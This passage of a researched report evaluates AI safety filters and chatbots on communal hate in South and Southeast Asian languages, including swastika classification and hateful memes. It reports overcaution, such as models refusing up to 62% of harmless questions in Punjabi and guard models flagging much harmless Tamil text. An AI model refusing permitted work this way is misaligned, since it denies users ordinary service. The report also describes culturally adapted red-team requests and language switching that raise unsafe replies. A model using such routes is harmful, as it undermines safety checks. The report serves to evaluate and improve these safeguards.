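| OpenAI moderation model | Online November 2026; language test 2024 | No, text only | None | 40 tested, including Bengali, Telugu, Marathi, Khmer, Vietnamese and Indonesian |
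| Microsoft Azure filters | Online June 2026 | Yes | Nazi, Confederate, Klan | Eight, none South or Southeast Asian |
| Hive visual classifier | Online January 2026 | Emblems only | Nazi, Klan, Confederate; ISIS and al-Qaeda under terrorism | None given |
| AWS Rekognition, version 7 | 2024 | Emblems only | "Nazi Party", "White Supremacy", "Extremist" | None given |
| *ShieldGemma 2* | 2025 | Not by default; accepts custom policies | None | None given |
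| Meta Llama Guard 4 | Online March 2026 | Only with text; no AI-generated images | None | English with images; eight for text alone, including Hindi and Thai |
| OpenAI ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Yes | None | None given |

The Rekognition and ShieldGemma 2 rows are based on the oldest documents, and newer releases may differ. ChatGPT Images 2.5 also has a successor, which OpenAI released in November 2026 (*Introducing Images 2.6*).

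### Languages

Language matters for pictures too, because they can come with written requests and captions. Microsoft specifically trained and tested its text filters in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Its product page still had the same list in August 2026. Yet in *Azure AI Content Safety*, Microsoft advertises support for more than 100 languages.

Microsoft's filter will score a sentence in Bengali or Burmese, but the company warns that quality may vary outside the eight languages and tells customers to do their own testing. A small company in Dhaka that bought the service for its wider language coverage would have to collect and label its own examples of hateful Bengali content to find out whether the filter works.

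Meta covers somewhat more of the region. It trained Llama Guard 3 in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, according to *Llama Guard*, a guide from the software company Mozilla.ai. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the newer model supports the same languages for text alone, but text accompanying an image should be in English. The model's intended use therefore includes a Hindi insult typed by itself but not the same insult under a photograph.

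OpenAI's results are the best evidence that some large American makers do not neglect the region's languages. Besides the Bengali and Telugu gains already described, OpenAI reported a 4.6-fold improvement in Marathi and a 70% improvement for languages with little training text, such as Khmer. The new model did better in Vietnamese and Indonesian than the old one did in English. These results come from internal tests on text, and OpenAI did not report hate separately from the other categories.

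Asian companies advertise more regional coverage. Jio, an Indian telecoms company, says in *Content Moderation* that its filter recognises Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi and Bengali, among other languages. The filter can also check text extracted from pictures, so it could in principle catch a slur printed on a meme. Alibaba Cloud, the cloud division of the Chinese company Alibaba, offers a text filter that covers 38 languages, adjusts its policies for each language and region, and gives moderators an English translation. But both products check text, so neither would help with a picture that contains no words.

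### Religion and caste are in the definitions

Western makers' written definitions of hate suggest that they did consider communal hate, despite the missing symbols. OpenAI's definition names religion, ethnicity and caste. *ShieldGemma* (2024), the report on Google's earlier text filter, has a similar list and also covers content that dehumanises or vilifies a protected group. Under Meta's definition, which also includes religion and caste, models should not produce content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". By that standard, the "love jihad" story is hateful even without a slur.

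These three definitions name no symbols, so they don't favour Western ones. A moderator who knew about Logain could apply any of them to a caption celebrating "cauliflower farming". The moderator could also apply Microsoft's text definition, which classes praise for genocide or for violence against a group as high severity.

The weakness may lie in the examples filters learn from. Google's ShieldGemma Team described how it produced them for its 2024 text filter. A language model wrote hateful and harmless requests on many topics, in English only. The team selected 10,500 examples for training and had three people label each one. To create more, a model changed the group mentioned in an example, such as Japanese people, to another ethnic group and kept the original label. Human checkers removed bad results.

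Swapping group names teaches a filter that an insult is hateful whoever the target is. This helps with generic insults but much less with tropes, because a trope is about a particular group. Replacing "Muslim" with "Buddhist" in a "love jihad" accusation produces a story that few people tell. Swapping names also can't produce the coded cauliflower images, because they name no group. The team listed gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion as examples of categories in which it swapped groups. It did not list caste, although the definition includes it.

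Microsoft's published examples also lean Western. Its examples of hateful pictures include antisemitic imagery, eugenics and a Confederate flag displayed with guns. The most severe example of a picture combined with text uses a photograph of Hitler. The harmless look-alikes are Western too. Microsoft gives the Union Jack as a flag with a cross that is not Confederate, and Hive adds Norway's flag. Someone who learned to label pictures from these examples could tell the Union Jack from the Confederate flag but would have no practice with a sticker from Myanmar's anti-Muslim 969 movement.

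OpenAI reports that the 69,000 purpose-made examples described above also raised an earlier OpenAI model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. (The measure, AUPRC, summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect.) OpenAI did not make those examples for South or Southeast Asian hate, so the result shows only that a classifier's ability to detect hate depends heavily on its examples. It is still a reason to doubt that adding another word to a definition would achieve much.

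### Unpublished rules and general knowledge

Published definitions are a poor guide to what a filter will catch. A classifier can recognise symbols that no document mentions and miss ones that its maker names, and benchmarks are needed to measure how often it misses them. Companies may also use more detailed rules internally, and they have reason to keep lists of coded terms private, since publishing them would help people evade the filter.

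Published lists are even less informative about newer filters. ChatGPT Images 2.5 checks pictures with a "safety reasoning model" for text and images, which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent of a request and about OpenAI's content policies. If its training data included text about Logain, the model might apply the hate policy to a picture of a cauliflower without having a label for it. Rekognition uses fixed labels, so Amazon would have to add one for this imagery or a customer would have to train one.

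The test results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 do not show whether the model has this knowledge. OpenAI published percentages without counts, but the hate figures are consistent with a test of 555 prompts in which two hateful pictures reached the user. If a few dozen of those prompts concerned communal hate, the filters did well on them, at least according to OpenAI's automated labels. If none did, the test did not measure how well the filters detect it. The extremism figures, which show no failures, are consistent with a test of as few as 39 prompts.

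OpenAI's results may also include some communal pictures under "other", a category that groups religious figures and religious satire with jailbreak attempts and compromising pictures of real people. A degrading picture of a Hindu god or the Prophet Muhammad could belong there, even if it is meant to humiliate a religious community. In that category, 1.64% of prompts produced a violating picture that reached the user.

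### The swastika

Hive publishes a rule for telling Nazi swastikas from religious ones. Its Nazi class covers swastikas "in the style used to represent the Nazi party (i.e., clockwise form)". Hive exempts symbols used outside Nazi contexts, such as the "left facing" swastika of older Eurasian cultures.

In the clockwise, or right-facing, swastika, the top arm bends to the right. The Nazis used this form, usually tilted 45 degrees so that it stands on a corner. Hindus and Jains also usually draw the swastika facing right. The left-facing form is less common in Hinduism, where some people associate it with night or the goddess Kali. Buddhists use both forms, and the left-facing one is standard in East Asia. It has long marked temples on Japanese maps.

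| Swastika | Usual direction | Usual position | Result if the filter used direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi | Right | Tilted 45 degrees | Correctly flagged |
| Hindu | Right | Upright | Wrongly flagged |
| Jain | Right | Upright | Wrongly flagged |
| East Asian Buddhist | Left | Upright | Correctly allowed |

The direction a swastika faces therefore distinguishes the Nazi symbol from most East Asian Buddhist swastikas but not from most Hindu and Jain ones. A filter that relied on direction would flag doorstep decorations at Diwali, wedding invitations and the emblem of the Jain faith. Suppose, with invented numbers, an Indian marketplace receives 1,000 photographs containing swastikas, of which 990 are religious and 10 are Nazi. If 90% of the religious ones face right, the filter would flag 891 of them along with the 10 Nazi ones, so about 99% of the flagged photographs would be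 religious.

Hive's wording allows a different outcome. "Style" could include the tilt and the Nazi colours (black on a white disc against red), and the exemption for non-Nazi contexts could cover a right-facing swastika on a temple. Religious swastikas also look different in other ways. Hindus often paint them in red or yellow with a dot between each pair of arms, and the Jain emblem has three dots and a crescent above the swastika. A classifier trained on enough correctly labelled pictures could tell most religious swastikas from Nazi ones, regardless of the written rule about direction.

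Photographs can also reverse a symbol's direction. Selfie cameras often save a mirror image, and a symbol on a glass door appears reversed when someone photographs it from inside. Developers commonly add mirrored copies of pictures to the training data to make it more varied. If Hive did this without correcting for it, the classifier would have learned to ignore direction, and East Asian Buddhist swastikas would lose their protection too.

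An ordinary test of wrongful blocking could easily miss that a filter wrongly flags religious swastikas. If a test set of 10,000 harmless pictures included 20 religious swastikas and the filter flagged 18 of them, its wrongful blocking rate would rise by only 0.18 percentage points. A tester would need a separate set of Hindu, Jain and Buddhist swastikas, facing both ways, to see that the filter was getting nearly all of them wrong.

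## Text benchmarks in South and Southeast Asian languages

Most published tests of safety filters in the region's languages use text. These tests are relevant to hate imagery because text filters often check the written request for a picture, and platforms can check captions and the words printed on a meme. A filter that misses a hateful request in Burmese can't block the picture before it is generated. Text tests reveal little about how well filters detect hateful pictures without words, such as a drawing of a snake in a skullcap.

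Some benchmarks give texts to a moderation classifier and measure its miss rate, the share of harmful texts it fails to label as harmful. Others send requests to a chat model and grade its replies, usually with a judge model. A chat model can score well without refusing. For example, if a user asks whether one caste is superior to the others, the model can explain why none is.

### Classifiers in Southeast Asian languages

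SEA-SafeguardBench, a test set by Tasawong and colleagues, contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English, Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese.

The general part has 600 prompts with responses, taken from three English safety collections. Fluent speakers corrected machine translations of them, so every language has the same items. For the "in-the-wild" part, people from seven countries chose local topics and wrote a harmless and a harmful prompt about each. For the "content generation" part, the researchers took lists of things one should not do in each country and turned them into requests, such as one for an article encouraging the behaviour. Four annotators then labelled each request and response as safe, sensitive or harmful.

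Communal hate is a small part of this benchmark. The instructions to the prompt writers list 15 kinds of harm, and the main scores combine them all. Only one of the 15 is hate, which includes hate based on religion, ethnicity or caste. Some of the cultural items aren't hateful by most definitions. For example, a request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy and a request for a blog post saying that people in Myanmar may criticise Buddhism were both labelled harmful by annotators. Many people would want a filter to allow the second request. The cultural scores therefore measure agreement with local annotators about what is inappropriate, a much broader category than communal hate.

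The general part gives the clearest comparison between languages, with 349 harmful and 251 harmless prompts in each language. The miss rates in this table follow from the F1 scores and wrongful blocking rates that Tasawong and colleagues report.

| Language | OpenAI moderation | Azure AI Content Safety | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46% | 58% | 21% |
| Vietnamese | 59% | 77% | 26% |
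| Indonesian | 60% | 69% | 27% |
| Thai | 64% | 77% | 29% |
| Malay | 65% | 77% | 30% |
| Tagalog | 78% | 84% | 29% |
| Tamil | 88% | 73% | 31% |
| Burmese | 100% | 88% | 43% |

All three filters missed more in every regional language than in English. The two commercial filters have high miss rates even in English, perhaps because the test includes kinds of harm they were not built to catch. The increase from English is therefore more informative than the miss rate itself. For Burmese, that increase is 54 percentage points with OpenAI's filter, 30 with Microsoft's and 22 with Llama Guard 3.

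OpenAI's filter flagged none of the 349 harmful prompts in Burmese. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the filter's scores ranked the prompts no better than chance. Its AUPRC was 58.3 out of 100, and random scores would get about 58.2, the percentage of prompts that are harmful. In Vietnamese and Indonesian, where OpenAI had itself reported good results, the filter's AUPRC was about 86.

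Some filters also block more harmless text in these languages than in English. Llama Guard 4 flagged 9.2% of harmless prompts in English, 36.3% in Burmese and 45.4% in Tamil. It flagged 11.2% in Thai, which Meta lists as a supported language. An image generator that uses this filter could block nearly half of harmless requests in Tamil.

Tasawong and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to classify the prompts, and GPT-4o showed a smaller gap between English and the regional languages than OpenAI's moderation filter did. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, scored 94.9 in English and averaged 92.3 in the regional languages. The filter scored 88.0 and 78.3.

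### Local topics and local taboos

The cultural parts of the benchmark test whether local content is harder than general content, even in English. The table gives the average AUPRC on prompt classification for the 24 models in the published results.

| Part of the benchmark | Harmful prompts | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58% | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| In-the-wild | 50% | 94.5 | 88.4 |
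| Content generation | 22% | 51.7 | 46.1 |

Local names and festivals did not by themselves cause the models difficulty. The in-the-wild prompts are full of them, and the models did better on those prompts than on the general ones. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' intent, which is clearly harmless or clearly harmful whatever place they mention. For example, a request for a picture of a mob attacking a named mosque would be clearly harmful whichever mosque it named.

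The average score was 36 points lower on the content generation prompts than on the general part, in English as well as in the regional languages. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the models lack information about the local norms and taboos that make these requests harmful. This is probably right, but the drop exaggerates the problem because AUPRC depends on how common harmful items are. Random scores would get about 58 on the general part but only 22 on the content generation part. In English, the models covered about 71% of the distance between random and perfect on the general part and 38% on the content generation part. This adjustment is rough, but it still leaves a large difference.

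The labels also make the test harder. Annotators labeled 52% of the content generation prompts "sensitive", meaning they might upset a group without harming anyone. Tasawong and colleagues count these as safe when scoring prompts, so flagging them lowers a filter's score.

Results for single countries need even more caution. Tasawong and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of only 16.9 on the Burmese content generation prompts written in English, and suggest that the model has had too little exposure to Burmese culture. But only 16 of the 430 Burmese prompts in this part are harmful across both languages, so the English half has about eight harmful prompts and 207 harmless ones. A filter that caught all eight and wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless prompts would still have an F1 score of only about 43.

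The models were also overconfident. Tasawong and colleagues expected sensitive items to score in the middle of the range, but the three models they examined mostly rated them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. A platform that sends only mid-range scores to human moderators would therefore miss many of the cases where local judgment is most useful.

Llama Guard 3's judgments also depended heavily on the wording of the request. It misjudged more than 99% of the cases in which the request was acceptable but the reply was not. Annotators had called most of these pairs sensitive, so many were borderline. Still, these cases resemble a problem with images, in which a request for a field of vegetables can produce a picture with a hateful meaning that isn't apparent from the request.

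SEAHateCheck also tests classifiers, but it covers only hate speech, so it is closer to the subject of this report. Test cases with slang were the hardest, and scores were lowest in Tagalog.

### Chat models in Indian languages

The largest refusal test for South Asia is *IndicSafe*, for which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts in English. Native speakers translated the prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Ten chat models answered all 6,000 translated prompts, producing 60,000 replies.

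More of this benchmark concerns communal hate. In each language, 45 prompts are about religious hatred or provocation, 45 about discrimination by gender or caste, and 49 about hate speech, including ethnic and regional slurs. These three groups make up 28% of the prompts, although some of them deal only with gender. Another 125 are harmless questions, such as one about the capital of an Indian state.

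GPT-4o, the judge model, labelled 50.5% of replies safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous across all models and languages. These shares differed greatly between models.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Command A | 59.2% | 12.9% | 8.8% | 19.1% |
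| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 56.9% | 7.6% | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 56.4% | 8.7% | 22.7% | 12.2% |
| Command R | 33.8% | 33.5% | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, produced about half of all the unsafe replies. Many of these replies may reflect poor ability in languages such as Odia and Telugu rather than hate, because the judge's instructions count factual errors as unsafe. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, but the judge labelled only 4.6% of Qwen's replies "safe", so Qwen failed to give a safe answer to at least 80% of the harmless prompts.

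Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that more than 60% of replies in the political and religious categories were either unsafe or refusals, and that models handled caste slightly better. The results for religion and caste are hard to interpret because unsafe replies and refusals are opposite outcomes. A safety filter should refuse a request for a text inciting violence against Muslims, for example, so a combined figure of 60% could describe a very cautious model or a dangerous one.

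In one of their examples, models were asked whether Brahmins are superior to other castes. The replies were labelled "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take this as evidence that users could get around safety controls by switching languages. But under their method the labels describe the replies, so the example may instead suggest that the models handled the question well in Telugu and badly in English and Hindi.

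### Refusals of harmless questions

Refusals of harmless prompts are easier to interpret because they are always mistakes. Overall, models refused between 4% and 9% of them. Mistral 7B had the highest rate, refusing 77 of 125 questions (61.6%) in Punjabi. Qwen 1.5 refused 33.6% in Hindi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found the lowest rates with Grok-3 and OpenAI's model.

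The Llama 4 result is the most worrying of these because the model otherwise did well, with 79% of its replies labelled safe. A developer who saw only the overall score would not know that the model refuses nearly a quarter of harmless questions in Telugu. If the language model that screens an image generator's requests behaved the same way, it would block ordinary requests for posters or greeting cards.

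High refusal rates on harmless questions also make refusals of hateful ones weaker evidence that a model can detect hate. A model that refuses most Punjabi prompts will refuse many hateful ones without detecting the hate.

### What 12.8% agreement means

In *IndicSafe*, labels agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that identical prompts lead to different safety judgments almost 90% of the time when the language changes. This figure does not by itself show that a model's behaviour in Tamil is almost unrelated to its behaviour in Hindi.

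The measure is much stricter than it sounds. A prompt counts as consistent only if one model's replies receive the same label in all 12 languages, so a single different label out of 12 makes it inconsistent. Suppose each version independently had an 84% chance of matching the usual label for that prompt. The chance that all 12 would match is

0.84¹² ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. Agreement of 12.8% is therefore compatible with a model that behaves in its usual way about five times out of six. In reality the versions are not independent, because some prompts cause trouble in every language and others in none, so this is only an illustration. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give a less strict consistency figure for each model, which ranges from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3.

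Some of the disagreement comes from the judge, GPT-4o. On a sample of 3,000 replies, its labels agreed with those of human annotators with a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for religious hate and 0.61 for gender and caste, and ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The labels are hard to apply, and the human annotators agreed with one another only slightly more often, with a kappa of 0.67.

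Even a fairly good judge's errors have a large effect on an all-or-nothing measure. In a separate check of 400 replies, the judge called 33 unsafe replies safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors were independent, a model that behaved identically in every language would receive 12 correct labels for only 0.88¹², or about 22%, of prompts. Errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would make the effect smaller, but grading may still account for a large part of the apparent inconsistency.

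The four labels also overlap. The judge's instructions allow it to label an appropriate refusal "safe", even though refusals have their own label. A model that refused a request in all 12 languages could therefore receive both labels and count as inconsistent.

Replies could also be cut short. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri limited each reply to 200 tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, and many models split Indian scripts into very small pieces. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Nvidia model, which was not in the test, needed about 2.1 tokens per word in Hindi, 3.9 in Kannada and 5.0 in Malayalam. At those rates, 200 tokens would hold about 97 words of Hindi but only 40 of Malayalam. In one published example from *IndicSafe*, the judge called a Kannada reply about religious conversion ambiguous because it was incomplete.

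The models did behave differently across languages, however, giving more refusals and ambiguous replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi and more safe replies in Hindi and Marathi. The standard deviation of a model's safe rate across languages ranged from 4 points for Qwen 1.5 to 14 for Command A. Qwen's rate varied little because it was close to zero in every language. These figures are more reliable than the 12.8% because a single odd label barely changes them.

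The prompts were all in native scripts, so they leave out Hindi in Latin letters, which guard models handled badly in the study by Sabadin and colleagues. They also leave out Sinhala, the language of Sri Lanka's majority.

### Newer models and smaller tests

Newer models have replaced the ten tested in *IndicSafe*, so the older models' scores are mainly of historical interest. Raj and colleagues ran nearly all of the benchmark on Gnani Evon v3.3, a model that the Indian company Gnani.AI trained for English and eight Indian languages. The model's overall accuracy was 86.5%.

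| Category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Harmless questions | 97.9% |
| Offensive or hate speech | 89.8% |
| Religious hatred or provocation | 80.1% |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 70.3% |

These accuracy scores can't be compared with the earlier percentages of safe and unsafe replies, so they don't measure how much newer models have improved. Within this model, gender and caste scored lowest of the nine categories, almost 20 points below general hate speech. This is consistent with the idea that insults are easier to recognise than claims about caste. The evidence is limited, because the gender and caste category has only 45 different prompts and hate speech only 49, translated into 12 languages. A few awkwardly written prompts could change a score by several points.

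The model's developers also found that reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and tool use disrupted the model's choice of language. After this training, it replied in English to 91.7% of items in one Indian-language reading test, up from 8.7%. The training had not rewarded it for answering in the user's language. This was not a safety test, but a similar shift could affect a judge model that relies on the language or form of a reply. A developer would have to repeat the safety tests to find out.

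India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has published a set of tests, *Inspect India Evals* (2026). Its refusal test uses six categories of harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. One category covers requests for content that would incite violence between religious or caste communities, and others include harassment and fraud. All five open models in the pilot refused every request they received.

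Each model received only five requests, too few to cover six categories, let alone compare languages within them. A model that refused only 55% of such requests would refuse all five about one time in 20. The ministry's researchers describe the results as preliminary and recommend at least 50 items per task. Until someone runs the full test, the 100% figure is almost no evidence of how the models handle communal hate.

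Tasawong and colleagues also tested chat models in Southeast Asian languages. On the general prompts, GPT-4.1 gave safe replies 98.9% of the time in English and 98.4% in the regional languages. For Llama 3.1 (70B), the rate fell from 90.9% in English to 83.6% in the regional languages. Llama Guard 3 judged all of these replies. Because it is weaker at spotting harmful replies in the regional languages, it probably missed more of them there, and the true gaps may be larger.

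GPT-4.1's safe rate was lower for prompts on local topics, at 86.7% in English and 81.8% in the regional languages. But Tasawong and colleagues changed judges for these prompts, using PolyGuard for English and Google's Gemma 3 for the other languages, so the five-point difference combines the effects of language and judge.

### Separating language from cultural knowledge

A filter can miss a hateful request in Thai because it processes Thai poorly or because it lacks the background knowledge to recognize the request as hateful. Better translation could help with the first problem, but the hateful meaning would still be implicit in the translated request, so the filter would need that background knowledge to detect it.

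To separate the effects of language and content, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, kept the language the same and changed the content. They prepared two versions of each harmful request in Thai, Khmer, Japanese and Korean, one translated directly from English and the other adapted to local threats, social norms and laws. They then sent both versions to four small open models.

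The adapted requests produced unsafe replies more often than the translated ones, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Choi and colleagues found an increase in all 16 combinations of language and model, and in 44 of 48 combinations of language and type of harm. Both versions were in the same language, so a general inability to read Thai or Khmer can't explain the difference. A benchmark made only of translated requests would have made the models look safer than they were.

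The adapted versions differed greatly from the direct translations in cultural content. On a scale of cultural depth from 0 to 3, the translations averaged 0.17 and the adapted versions scored as high as 2.51. But some of the 9.3 points could come from better writing, since direct translations often sound stilted and a natural, specific request may be easier for a model to fulfil. The average also covers many kinds of harm besides hate, and two of the four languages are from outside the region.

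*ThaiSafetyBench* found a similar pattern when it tested 24 models on 1,954 malicious prompts in Thai, some general and some based on Thai culture and society. The Thai-specific prompts succeeded more often, and closed models were generally safer than open ones. As in the other chat-model tests, these results combine many types of harm. Choi and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they paired each adapted request with a translated one that had the same underlying aim.

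The results of Tasawong and colleagues allow the opposite comparison, with the same content in different languages. The average classifier's AUPRC was between 5 and 6 points lower in regional languages than in English in every part of the benchmark, with similar drops for general and cultural prompts. But the classifiers also did badly on the content generation prompts in English, which language can't explain.

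Oppong and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewriting requests with local idiom and setting made almost no difference inside the models they studied, but those requests remained openly harmful after the rewriting. Filters also handled the in-the-wild prompts well, and these combine local detail with clear intent. Local detail seems to become a problem mainly when a filter cannot recognise the harm without it.

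The reasons filters fail vary by language, which average figures don't show. In Burmese, poor language ability is clearly a major problem for some filters, since OpenAI's classifier failed even on direct translations of general prompts. In Indonesian or Vietnamese, the same classifier handles the language well enough that missing cultural knowledge may matter more.

Translating image-generation requests into English before filtering might therefore catch much of the hate that a filter misses in Burmese, but it would help much less with coded hate. Accurately translated, Ashok Singhal's caption reads "Bihar approves cauliflower farming", and there is no more reason for an English filter to block that sentence than for a Hindi filter to block the original.

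Telling a model to consider local culture helps only if its training covered that culture. Tasawong and colleagues added an instruction to consider the norms of the relevant country and repeated the test on the content generation prompts. The score of Gemma-SEA-LION, a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text, rose by 7.3 points in the regional languages and 3.5 in English. GPT-4o's score fell by 1.5 points in the regional languages and 0.2 in English, and Llama 3.3's fell by 2.7 and 0.6.

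Gemma-SEA-LION was not trained on the benchmark's safety data, so its gain suggests that ordinary regional text contains some of the knowledge a filter needs. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on culturally grounded safety data in eight languages. In the experiment by Tasawong and colleagues, someone also had to tell the model which country's norms to apply. An image generator doesn't always have this information, because a request in English could come from Yangon or Toronto, and one in Tamil from Chennai, Jaffna or Singapore.

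## Tests on hateful memes

A harmless picture and a harmless caption can be insulting when a meme combines them. *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context* (Cao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild example about food delivery riders. The text mentions Singapore's ban on e-scooters, and the picture imitates an online shop's "frequently bought together" offer. Together they mock older riders who use electric wheelchairs to ride legally on pavements. To get the joke, a viewer has to connect the text with the picture and know that the law bans scooters from pavements but lets older people apply to use these wheelchairs there.

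This meme targets older people, but communal memes such as Ashok Singhal's cauliflower post can work the same way. A model can fail on such a post by misreading the words, misidentifying the picture or lacking the knowledge that links them. Most tests combine these failures in a single score.

### The same memes in five countries

In *Multi³Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) built the first meme dataset with the same memes in several languages and labels from several countries. They started with English memes from a website where users add captions to stock pictures. They used a language model to help find captions that seemed hateful only when read with a description of the picture, and two people removed wordplay because it is hard to translate. Native speakers then corrected machine translations into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and the researchers printed the new captions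 on the original pictures. This produced 300 memes in each of the five languages, including English.

At least five people from each of five countries (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) labelled every meme in their own language, and the majority label became that country's label. Since the picture and the caption's meaning stay the same across languages, differences between countries should come mainly from the annotators. Only the German annotators labelled a caption about arriving "just in time" for New Year in Cologne as hateful. Hundreds of people reported sexual offences in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a dispute about refugees.

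American and Indian annotators agreed on 67% of the memes, the lowest figure for any pair of countries. Nationality doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because random groups that Bui and colleagues formed from annotators in all five countries agreed on only about 79% of the memes. The difference between the United States and India therefore added about 12 percentage points of disagreement.

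Bui and colleagues then asked five large vision-language models whether each meme was hateful, using 50 combinations of model, meme language and input format. The models' answers were closest to the American labels in 42 combinations and furthest from the Indian labels in 30. On the English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones. American annotators matched only 67% of the Indian labels, slightly more than GPT-4o did.

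Giving the instructions in another culture's main language, such as Hindi, did not remove the preference for American labels. Telling GPT-4o to judge whether a meme was hateful in India lowered its agreement with Indian annotators by about three points.

The models may match American labels better partly for reasons other than culture. American annotators agreed with one another more than Indian annotators did, and consistent labels are easier for any model to match. They also called fewer memes hateful (51%, compared with 60% in India), which favours a model that rarely labels memes hateful. Still, a small model trained on Indian labels matched 69.4% of them, up from 62.3% before training. The same model trained on American labels matched 65.9% of the Indian labels, so about half of the gain seems to have come from learning the task and the rest from learning Indian judgments.

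The collection offers little evidence about symbols native to India. Bui and colleagues searched the website for meme templates about Hinduism and found too few to include. The collection has 22 memes about Islam, 15 about India and none about Hindus as a religious group. Memes that began on an English-language website and still made sense in Mandarin are also unlikely to depend on knowledge of local events, such as a massacre in Bihar.

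### Memes made in Bengali

*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used existing collections of memes made for speakers of Bengali, Arabic, English, German, Italian and Spanish. Of the 6,852 Bengali memes, 37% are hateful. *Retrieval Augmented Enhanced Dual Co-Attention Framework* (2026) uses the same Bengali collection and reports that its labels divide the targets into individuals, communities, organisations and society. Many of the hateful memes are therefore not communal.

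The researchers tested seven general-purpose vision-language models and two specialised detectors. The table shows results for four of the general-purpose models, given instructions in English and no examples.

| Model | Macro F1, Bengali / English | Hateful memes missed, Bengali / English | Harmless memes flagged, Bengali / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 / 0.65 | 70% / 52% | 6% / 22% |
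| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 / 0.65 | 50% / 30% | 18% / 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 / 0.57 | 81% / 67% | 7% / 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 0.52 / 0.65 | 73% / 25% | 20% / 43% |

All four models missed a larger share of hateful memes in Bengali than in English, by 14 to 48 percentage points, but they also flagged fewer harmless ones. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 62% in Bengali and 63% in English, Llama's was 56% in both languages, and GPT-4o mini's was slightly higher in Bengali. These three models told hateful and harmless memes apart about as well in both languages but were less likely to call a Bengali meme hateful. A lower threshold for flagging memes might catch some of the hateful ones they missed. It would help Qwen much less, because its balanced accuracy was 66% in English but only 53.5% in Bengali, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

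The Bengali and English collections are not matched. Facebook designed the English memes to be hard for models that look at only the picture or only the words, so the Bengali memes may be easier. The error rates are also unstable. For English memes, "native" instructions and English instructions are the same, yet GPT-4o mini's rate of wrongly flagged memes was 45% in one condition and 29% in the other. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but a filter that misses at least half of hateful Bengali memes is still weak.

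### Translation, instructions and examples

Wang and colleagues also tested the common practice of translating a meme before checking it. They put each caption through Google Translate but left the picture unchanged, including any words printed on it. The models generally did best with the original caption. Two native speakers rated a sample of the Bengali-to-English translations at 3 out of 4 for preserving meaning. Sarcasm often disappeared, which could make a hateful meme look harmless.

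Translation can also make a harmless meme look hateful. In one Arabic meme, an exaggerated complaint during a couple's argument became "You made me hate girls" in English. The original verb is much weaker than "hate".

Cao and colleagues found that translation could help. Their system read the words in a Singaporean meme, translated them into English and gave the result to a model along with the picture. This raised the AUC of a trained LLaVA model from 0.73 to 0.80 but made almost no difference to Qwen2-VL, which is better at reading text in pictures. Translation probably helped LLaVA because it supplied words the model could not read before, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced captions that the models already had as text. Translating a Bengali caption for a model that already reads Bengali could therefore make detection worse.

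Wang and colleagues' Bengali results do not show that native-language instructions significantly improve detection, although the paper concludes that native-language instructions and examples do. When the instructions were in Bengali, Gemini's score barely changed, Llama's rose from 0.54 to 0.58, GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and Qwen's fell from 0.52 to below 0.45. InstructBLIP, a much weaker model, improved from 0.29 to 0.46.

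The models also received one hateful and one harmless example, which native speakers had chosen as typical of the language. With English instructions, the Bengali examples raised InstructBLIP's and Llama's scores to 0.60 and Gemini's to 0.64, but lowered GPT-4o mini's to 0.61 and Qwen's to 0.50.

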